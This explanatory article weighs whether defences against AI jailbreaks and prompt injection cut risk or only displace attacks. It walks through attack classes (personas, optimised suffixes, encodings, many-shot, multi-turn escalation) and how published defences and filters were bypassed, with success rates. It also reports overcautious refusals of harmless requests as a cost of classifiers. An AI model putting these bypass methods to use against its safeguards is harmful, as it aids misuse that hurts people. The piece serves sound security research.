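# Do jailbreak defences lower the risk or move the attacks elsewhere?

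## What it means for an attack to move instead of stopping

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers have worked hard on defences against jailbreaks, but people who study these defences disagree about how much they have improved safety. A defence that stops one kind of attack lowers the risk if the attackers then give up. If they get the same result another way, the attack has only moved, and the total risk may stay the same or even grow.

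Those who see progress point to the effort a jailbreak now takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed minutes to jailbreak the older one and hours to jailbreak the newer one. Sceptics point to the new attacks that follow each fix. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that attackers routinely devise new attacks that succeed against new models. The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, added to the sceptics' case in November 2026 with a covert test of four widely used chatbots. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four refused at first, but each produced a plan for a violent attack in under 12 hours once the investigators used known kinds of jailbreak. The Office withheld which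 company's chatbot produced which plan, so outsiders cannot learn from the test whether the better-defended ones held out longer.

Both camps can be right because their evidence is about different things. Hours of expert effort measure how hard one way in is, and a new attack shows that another way exists. Neither measures how many attacks happen or how much harm they do.

### How a model comes to refuse

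A language model picks up dangerous knowledge from the text it learns from. Its developer then trains it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like those rated highly. If raters reward refusals of harmful requests, refusals become more likely. In adversarial training, the developer also writes attacks against the model and trains it to resist them. The dangerous knowledge usually remains in the model after this training, and the learned refusals can fail when a request looks unlike those used in training.

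Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, developers surround it with other safeguards, meaning measures against misuse. Filters screen what users send and what the model answers. Monitoring systems check for suspicious patterns of use, and the company may ban the accounts responsible. Bengio and colleagues call this combination defence in depth. Every layer has weaknesses, but an attack has to get past all the layers to succeed. This protection depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can switch off the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

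A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party who hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. Some authors use "prompt injection" more loosely. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any input designed to circumvent safeguards, so a success rate for "prompt injection" means little unless the reader knows which attacks it includes.

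An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness and that one defence could stop together, so it covers far more than a single prompt. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks that combine into more than 100 million variants. They mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism carries over to new prompts. Blocking a famous prompt therefore does not stop the rest of its class.

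A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can act on it. For a chatbot, these include the user's message and the earlier conversation. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account, has a larger attack surface because everything it reads is another entry point.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, but many tests leave this attacker out. Timm and colleagues, for example, used only fixed attacks and excluded methods that adjust to the live model's responses. They found no universal jailbreak (one that works on most harmful requests in a domain) in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they caution that this result does not guarantee security.

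### Six ways to move

Criminologists faced the same problem decades earlier. Offenders who are blocked from one opportunity for crime may turn to another, which researchers call displacement. *Anticipated Consequences*, Hamilton-Smith's paper on evaluating burglary prevention in Britain, lists six forms. Offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of offence, or new offenders may replace those the police have removed. Each form has a counterpart in the misuse of AI, but the match is loose because a model, unlike a house, has no fixed location. Much of the evidence on AI also identifies openings that attackers could use without recording how many did.

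For jailbreaks, moving to another place means moving to another provider. If one company's model refuses a request, the user can take it to another company's, and Timm and colleagues estimated that the cost of breaking the leading models differed by more than a hundredfold in July 2026. A case from November 2026 may be an example. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, found that an unknown person had used a jailbroken model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to break into a European telecommunications provider and 13 affiliated firms. It is unknown whether refusals from other models led this person to DeepSeek. Without evidence that they did, the case shows only that an attacker used a weakly defended model, not that defences elsewhere displaced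 the attack.

An attack can move to a later date if the attacker waits for a less guarded model to catch up with the ones that refuse today. According to 2025 figures from the UK AI Security Institute, open models trailed the best proprietary ones by four to eight months. The Institute still counts the delay as a gain. Governments and companies can use it, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

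OpenAI's work with testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an example of a changed method. The testers had found conventional software flaws in an OpenAI product and at first thought them useless to attackers, because the product's design seemed to prevent their use. They then combined the flaws with the hijacking of an AI agent, and OpenAI reported that the combined attack worked about half the time. The episode is good evidence that a second method existed, but the testers were specialists whose job was to keep looking, so it is a poor guide to how many real attackers would have found it.

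An attacker who changes target has the same goal but attacks a different kind of system. The UK AI Security Institute warns that some routes to a model, such as interfaces that let customers train it further on their own data, may lack safeguards that the ordinary chatbot has. Someone blocked at the chatbot could try one of these other routes.

Changes in the type of offence are a concern because some subjects are better protected than others. The Institute's testers often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, while the numbers for chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests stayed about the same or rose. Someone who wants to do harm but has no firm plan could switch to a less protected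 subject.

The last form, a change of offender, would occur if a company banned a fraudster's account and another fraudster took their place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police, treats this as replacement and reserves "displacement" for people who change their own behaviour to keep offending. The distinction makes no difference to victims, but it matters to a developer that wants to know whether bans persuade anyone to stop.

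An attack can move in several ways at once. Hamilton-Smith gives the example of offenders who move to another district because of new street lights and also have to adapt their methods there. An attacker who switches AI providers may likewise need a different jailbreak.

### When a defence protects more than its target

A measure's good effects can also spread beyond the places, people, crimes or times it was aimed at. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. One of their examples is the University of Surrey, which put cameras over some of its car parks. Thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 incidents in the year before to 65 in the year after, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that they fell just as much in the one car park the cameras didn't cover. Offenders probably knew about the cameras but not which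 areas they covered.

In the mechanism Clarke and Weisburd call deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk of arrest. In another, which they call discouragement, the risk of arrest is unchanged but the crime no longer seems worth the trouble. On one British housing estate, burglars used to break in for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Removing the meters from homes that had already been burgled reduced the risk of burglary across the whole estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter in any given home.

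An AI developer would see a diffusion of benefits if banning users for weapons-related jailbreaks also made users wary of attempting fraud. One reason to expect a smaller effect than in a car park is that this kind of deterrence depends on offenders being unsure what the defences cover, and a user can find out what a chatbot refuses by asking it. Asking carries little risk unless the company also bans people for it.

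### The cheapest route

How far attackers move depends on what they want and how much risk and effort the alternatives involve. Clarke and Weisburd set out three positions. The first is that motives alone determine the volume of crime, so blocked offenders will always find something else. The second is that crime depends as much on available targets as on willing offenders, so fewer targets mean less crime. The third, their own, lies between these and comes from rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh benefits against risk and effort. *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) had earlier called a crime's particular mix of opportunities, costs and benefits its "choice-structuring properties". An offender moves if another crime offers a similar mix.

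A small model makes the reasoning exact. Call a route one complete way for an attacker to reach a goal, with its own cost. Each attacker has a budget, looks for the cheapest route, and attacks if that route costs no more than the budget. Now take 100 attackers whose budgets run evenly from $0 to $1,000. If the cheapest route costs m dollars, and m is no more than 1,000, the number who attack is

100 × (1 − m / 1,000).

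Suppose attackers can choose from three routes: A costs $50, B costs $300 and C costs $600. At first, 95 people attack, and all of them use A. The table shows what happens as a defender raises the cost of A and later of B.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Cheapest route | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $600 | A | 95 |
| $200 | $300 | $600 | A | 80 |
| $2,000 | $300 | $600 | B | 70 |
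| $2,000 | $2,000 | $600 | C | 40 |

When the cost of A rises from $50 to $2,000, attacks using A fall by 95, but total attacks fall by only 25. The 25 attackers who drop out have budgets between $50 and $300, and the other 70 switch to B. Raising the cost of A beyond $300, the cost of B, stops no one else, so further spending on defending against A achieves nothing until B costs more.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has built a similar comparison into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

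Attacks by different routes can do different amounts of harm. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper's guide to jailbreaks, says that a jailbroken chatbot may produce only forbidden text, whereas a jailbroken model with access to company systems can expose data or set off automated actions. Count the harm of one attack by A as 1, so that total harm starts at 95. If each of the 70 attacks by B does half as much harm, the move from A to B lowers the total to 35. If each does twice as much, the total rises to 140, even though the defence stopped every attack it was meant to stop. The defence increases total harm whenever an attack by B does more than about 1.36 times (95/70) the harm of an attack by A. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more.

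One of the model's unrealistic assumptions is that attackers know every route. If only half of the 70 who could use B have heard of it, and none of them has heard of C, then 35 attack. Burglars do seem to work with partial knowledge. Hamilton-Smith cites research in which they mostly took opportunities they noticed in passing, and Hesseling, in *Displacement*, found that offenders were most likely to move when the alternative was familiar or resembled the crime they had given up. Jailbreakers may be better informed, since they share methods on forums and in public code repositories.

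The model also assumes that switching takes no effort. If learning B takes $100 worth of effort, 60 attack instead of 70. The effort depends on the form of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* suggests that offenders may find it easier to change the time of a crime than the place. For a chatbot user, changing place can be as easy as opening an account with another company.

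The model also holds the cost of each route fixed. If the people who moved to B share their tools and its cost drops to $100, 90 people attack, almost as many as before the defence. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Falling costs therefore make the model understate displacement, while switching costs and attackers' ignorance of other routes make it overstate displacement.

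A less obvious assumption is that every route gives the attacker the same thing. When Germany's helmet laws made motorcycles harder to steal, few thieves switched to cars or bicycles, and Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offered the same thrill. Attackers can also scale back when opportunities shrink. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* observes that bank robbers do not need a fixed income from robbery and may settle for less when it gets harder.

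### Three questions to keep apart

The easiest question to answer is whether attacks of the defended class fell. This is the question developers' own tests address, although they produce a success rate or a number of hours rather than a count of real-world attacks. In the example, attacks of this class fell from 95 to none.

The same yes is compatible with total harm of 35, 70 or 140, so it doesn't show whether total harm fell. Finding that out requires adding up the harm over all routes, including those that the defender does not run and cannot observe. An AI company can count refusals on its own service, but it mostly can't see what the refused users did afterwards on someone else's.

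In the example, the defence plainly caused the rise in B, because nobody used B until A became harder to use and nothing else changed. Outside the example, B usually has users already, and their number may be growing for other reasons. Hamilton-Smith notes that the wider an evaluator searches for displaced crime, the more the search picks up ordinary fluctuation and unrelated events. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on the extreme case, in which blocked burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, and even total displacement would be undetectable. The presence or absence of a rise elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone moved.

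The usual remedy is to use two comparison areas. *Step 48* advises evaluators to pick one near the protected area, where displaced offenders would go, and another that those offenders can't reach, which shows what would have happened without the protection. For burglary, a river or motorway can keep offenders out of the second area. No such barrier separates two AI services open to the same users. If misuse rises at one after the other tightens its safeguards, evaluators need other evidence to trace the rise, such as its timing or signs that the same people moved.

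## Published prompt defences and the attacks that followed them

Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have published new kinds since. Papers on these attacks and the defences against them are the longest record of what happened to jailbreaks as developers blocked one class after another. Most of the attackers in these papers are researchers, so the record is better evidence of which attacks were possible than of which ones criminals used.

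### From personas to long conversations

In the first popular jailbreaks, users told the model to play a character without its usual rules. Developers relied mainly on refusal training at the time, and the personas worked by exploiting the model's training to follow instructions. Developers then trained models to refuse harmful role play as well. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested personas from a jailbreak-sharing site on two leading models with 32 harmful requests. The most successful persona got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer 75% of the requests, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all of them.

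In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program appends a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until an open-weight model complies. Refusal training had prepared models for requests that people might write, but these strings mostly look like gibberish. Some of the strings also worked on other companies' models.

Because gibberish is easy to detect, other researchers soon proposed filters that block text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Liu, Xu and colleagues then built AutoDAN, an attack that can get past such filters because its prompts are readable.

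Attacks using simple encodings or languages with little text online also date from 2023. Developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests using mostly ordinary text in widely spoken languages. A large model can often interpret a request in either form and answer it, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English.

By 2024 some models could accept a prompt as long as a book. In April of that year researchers at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Models learn from examples in the prompt, so they tend to continue the pattern. In the same month Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks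 Yet* that developers often train models to refuse using short conversations with a single request. Such training doesn't cover very long prompts or gradual approaches.

### Two explanations for why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to do several things at once. Simplified, the score that OpenAI's training method for an earlier model, InstructGPT, tries to maximise is

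score = reward − β × drift + γ × fit.

Reward measures how highly raters would judge the answer. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this training, and fit measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The developer chooses the positive weights β and γ. Refusing a harmful request earns reward. But after some prompts, a refusal would be very unlikely in ordinary text, so the model has to drift further to refuse. A model trained on this score therefore sometimes gives the likely continuation instead of refusing. Attackers look for prompts that have this effect.

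Wei and colleagues tested the idea by altering their own attacks. One attack set rules for the form of the answer, and these prevented the usual ways of refusing. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the harmful requests under these rules and with none when the researchers reversed them.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller one. Some inputs therefore fall within its abilities but outside its safety training, and a more capable model can be more vulnerable to them. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests in a standard computer format, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it could not make sense of the encoded text.

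Both causes give reason to expect new classes of attack. Competing objectives come from what the developer trains the model to do, so a larger model or more data won't remove them. Mismatched generalisation means that any new ability may be open to attack until safety training covers it. Attackers can also combine techniques. Three techniques that succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4 when used alone succeeded on 56% when combined, and a more elaborate combination reached 94%. Later attacks that used very long prompts or gradually escalating conversations fit that expectation well, since both depend on a model's ability to handle longer inputs.

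The account is less useful for predicting which class will come next, and it is broad enough that almost any jailbreak can be attributed to one of the two causes after the fact. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect confirmation, because the companies did not disclose how they had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second cause, hypothesising that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

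### Did closing old classes cause the new ones?

Most types of jailbreak attack appeared at around the same time. If each had been a response to the previous defence, they should have appeared one after another. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts 34 published attacks into seven types by how they work. Six of the types already had at least one member in 2023. Researchers were exploring many weaknesses at once, well before developers had closed the first ones.

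In August 2024, Li and colleagues used multi-turn attacks to beat four defences that had appeared in June or July of that year. The defences' designers had left multi-turn attacks out of their tests, although one such attack, Crescendo, was already public in April. The defences therefore can't have prompted the discovery of this class of attack.

Personas worked on GPT-4 but not on Claude v1.3, so comparing the two can also help check whether training against personas weakened Claude elsewhere. If it had, other attacks should have done better on Claude than on GPT-4. They did about equally well. Encoded requests succeeded on 38% of attempts with Claude and 34% with GPT-4, and the best combination of techniques succeeded on 84% and 94%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the alternatives to personas existed all along. Someone whose persona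 stopped working on Claude could have switched to one of them, which would still count as displacement even though the defence had not created the alternative.

AutoDAN is the best example of a new attack prompted by a defence. Optimised suffixes already worked on many models, so attackers had little reason to make them readable until someone proposed filtering out gibberish. But AutoDAN's designers were researchers responding to a published proposal, and their work doesn't show whether anyone with harmful aims did the same.

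Researchers also look for new attacks when the old ones still work, because a new attack makes a better paper. Javier Rando, a security researcher, complained in a post for ICLR Blogposts that much of the field produces small variations on known attacks to gain a few points of success rate. He sees little value in showing that a slight change to an attack defeats the patch against it. One would therefore expect a steady supply of jailbreak papers whether or not defences displace attackers. The dates support the narrower conclusion that defences probably had more influence on which attacks people used than on which attacks existed.

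### People against defences with near-zero scores

In tests reported by mid-2024, almost no attacks succeeded against several defences. Li and colleagues suspected the tests were too easy, because they mostly used automated attacks confined to a single message. They hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and let them hold whole conversations with the defended models. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same request.

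The defences all protected versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. RR and CYGNET use circuit breakers, a method that alters the model's internal activity to stop it from continuing a harmful answer. LAT disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of six attacks worked on it.

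| Defence | Automated attacks | Human red teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' own test) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The gap may exist because the red teamers were people, because they could use several messages, or both, since the automated attacks had neither advantage. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, but nobody had asked the red teamers to use only one, so some of those attacks might have worked in a single message. Li and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a direct comparison of people and programs, and note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than current automated attacks.

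In their comments, the red teamers described changing method because of a defence. Such accounts are rare in this literature. One had relied on a trick to break CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and then discovered another that did. Several said that RR reacted to certain words, so they switched to approaches that avoided those words. These are clear cases of displacement by method, although the red teamers were paid to keep trying.

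The study is less informative about how much the defences slowed attackers down. One red teamer estimated that CYGNET took 10 to 15 minutes longer to break than DERTA, but the measured averages differ by only about four minutes and leave out failed attempts. Li and colleagues also did not report the same human test on Llama without a defence, so it is unclear how much of the time attackers needed was due to the defences.

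Li and colleagues also tested RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The red teamers recovered some of the biological knowledge it should have removed, with a success rate 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. But they had no time limit for each question and spent 240 hours in total, and they still succeeded less often than against any of the other four defences. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in biology to recover this knowledge. If so, RMU may stop amateurs more reliably than specialists, and a single success rate would not show that difference.

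### The same mistake in image classifiers

Researchers had been through a similar cycle with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Many defences followed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later evaluations showed most of the improvised ones to be flawed. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that many defences worked only by obscuring the information that standard attacks used, and that a few adjustments to the attacks broke most of them. Tramèr and colleagues found much the same in 2020, often using attack methods that predated the defences.

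Attackers often broke the published prompt defences by adjusting a known method, without inventing a new class of attack. The designers had tested the defences against attacks that took no account of them.

One approach, adversarial training, did give real protection. In its stronger form, it generates the most damaging input changes it can find at each training step and trains the classifier on them. The protection covers only the kind of change used in training, such as altering every pixel by a small amount. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that increasing robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. A defence with this trade-off makes the second kind of attack easier, so the total number of successful attacks could rise.

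It is less clear whether language models show the same trade-off. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks and worse against human attackers, as one would expect from such a trade-off. However, the automated and human tests of CYGNET used different set-ups, and CYGNET and RR may differ in other ways.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks are a harder problem than adversarial images. Researchers could define the image problem exactly, for instance by allowing no pixel to change by more than 8 steps out of 255. But a jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. They also report an opposing view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem, because an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour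 and can do that by refusing too much.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied the lesson from image classifiers to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one and using plenty of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

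The attacks used by Nasr and colleagues all repeat a basic loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the best to improve the next round. The four families of attack differ in how they propose prompts. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text would help most, which requires access to the model's internals. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth family is human red teaming, for which the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

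Three of the defences rely on extra instructions. To stop prompt injection, Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. The fixed attacks supplied by AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third defence, RPO, adds text chosen by a program to resist known jailbreaks. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 98% of requests.

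Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR, on every HarmBench request. Schwinn and Geisler had already reported weaknesses in the method in July 2024, soon after it came out. StruQ failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search attack.

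Four more defences are filters that examine text for signs of an attack. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether the model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspect text, but the attackers could make the model switch tasks and still pass the check. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they knew fully how it worked.

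People did at least as well as the automated search. Across the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Among the people who tried all 29, the best had a 75% success rate.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the search results that was entirely new to the literature or the internet. For the defences based on extra instructions, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence. These defences had not moved attacks elsewhere, because the original kinds of attack still worked.

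Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, so their results bear less directly on jailbreaks than the paper's title might suggest. They also left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are strong evidence against the defences they tested and the usual way of testing defences, but not against every possible design.

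### How much cost the defences added

Nasr and colleagues say they set out to learn whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. They assume an attacker with large computing resources, as security researchers commonly do. In their view, a defence that can be beaten in a day on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure in the way that good encryption is.

That standard makes sense for a defence that has to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it is a poor guide to total risk. In the earlier example with 100 attackers, raising the cost of the cheapest route from $50 to $200 cut attacks from 95 to 80. The same defence would count as a complete failure in a test with an unlimited budget.

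The appendix to their paper has some evidence of how much effort the attacks took. The table below gives their AgentDojo results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario, and the fourth column gives the median number it needed when it succeeded. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts | Ordinary tasks completed |
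|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting raised the median number of attempts an attack needed by only one, which would hardly discourage anyone. PIGuard raised the median about three and a half times and stopped the attack entirely in 29% of scenarios. The median excludes those scenarios, so it understates how much effort PIGuard adds for the attacker. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which few companies would accept.

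Xu and colleagues define a defence's success rate as the proportion by which it reduces successful attacks:

defence success rate = (rate without defence − rate with defence) / rate without defence.

For PIGuard this is (30 − 0) / 30 = 1 against the fixed attack and (100 − 71) / 100 = 0.29 against the adaptive one. PIGuard therefore gives only partial protection against the adaptive attack, though the fixed-attack result alone would make the problem look solved. Partial protection might still be worth having if it reduced usefulness less.

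The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. With no added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with a median of 58 attempts, and in 100% against Gemini, with a median of 13. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini reduced the success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise it again. They may well be right, but the attack would then take more resources.

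Results from the human competition were less consistent. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Participants differed in skill, put more effort into some challenges than others, and could submit as often as they liked. These factors may have affected the rates more than the defence did, so the increase does not show that Spotlighting helped the attackers.

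Some of the automated attacks also had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. The search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence that a prompt was malicious. The reinforcement-learning attack used a private model without safety training and made 160 attempts per request, in 32 sessions of five, improving the attacking model between sessions. Nasr and colleagues count 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, for the older suffix search to produce one short suffix. However, the people in the competition succeeded with much less information, and once someone publishes a jailbreak that was hard to find, others can use it with very little effort.

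Researchers have only begun to measure systematically the computing and time that jailbreak attacks use. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone. In their own 2026 test, they ran 13 attacks against 5 defences, let the attacker revise prompts in response to the defended model, and recorded the computing and time each attack used. They also measured whether an attack developed on one model works on others, which matters to anyone who might switch providers.

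Rando criticises the field but accepts that the systems companies run have become more robust. He credits most of the improvement to the systems' complexity and secrecy, since an attacker faces several components at once and can't inspect them. Outside researchers can't inspect them either, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement would hold up against a determined attacker.

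## Classifiers around the model and the rising cost of a universal jailbreak

Attackers now also have to get past classifiers, which are filters trained to recognise harmful text. Nasr and colleagues broke four filters, so having one guarantees little. Anthropic's version has held up much better, even against people paid to break it, and is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can make jailbreaking much harder.

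### How the classifiers work

Anthropic starts from a written policy, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy on chemical weapons that allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic has a language model without refusal training use the policy to write many requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. It then translates, paraphrases and rewrites these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results together with a pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, it can edit the policy and generate new examples.

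The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score with each new token (a word or part of a word). If the score crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Anthropic trains the output classifier to predict from the opening of an answer whether the whole will be harmful, so that the system can stop it early. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that looks harmless and produces an answer that also looks harmless but is still useful.

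Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users. When Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for one system, they first set limits on wrong refusals. For example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points in a public collection of multi-message chats. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

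Even a low rate of wrong refusals matters because attacks are rare. Suppose ten in every million requests are for help with a weapon, and a system blocks 95% of those and 0.4% of the rest. It then blocks nine or ten of the weapon requests and about 4,000 harmless ones.

### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bounty programme that paid people for finding jailbreaks. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 3,200 to 7,400 hours on this. The top reward was $15,000, for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports submitted met this standard. When Sharma and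 colleagues counted only fully detailed answers, no report covered more than five questions, and no participant covered more than six across all their reports.

The price of this protection was a prototype that also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

Some well-known classes of attack were absent from the successful reports, including many-shot jailbreaking, which works on models without classifiers even though the request remains openly harmful. Many of the highest-scoring participants instead exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some reworded questions until they were almost harmless, while others obtained very long answers that earned points for their length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that a software error had let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers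 target a system's weakest component. Fooling a grader does not help anyone build a weapon, so the scores probably overstate how much dangerous help the participants obtained.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the contest. In his view, a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a novice to need reliable help at many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a model based on the best participant's results. In a simplified version, an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one. The probability of getting all ten is

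0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 165. This reasoning is weaker for a trained attacker who needs help with only one or two steps. It also matters which steps those are, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions and only four answered the hardest.

Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the same research, reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals fall most heavily on people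 with legitimate scientific questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing cost.

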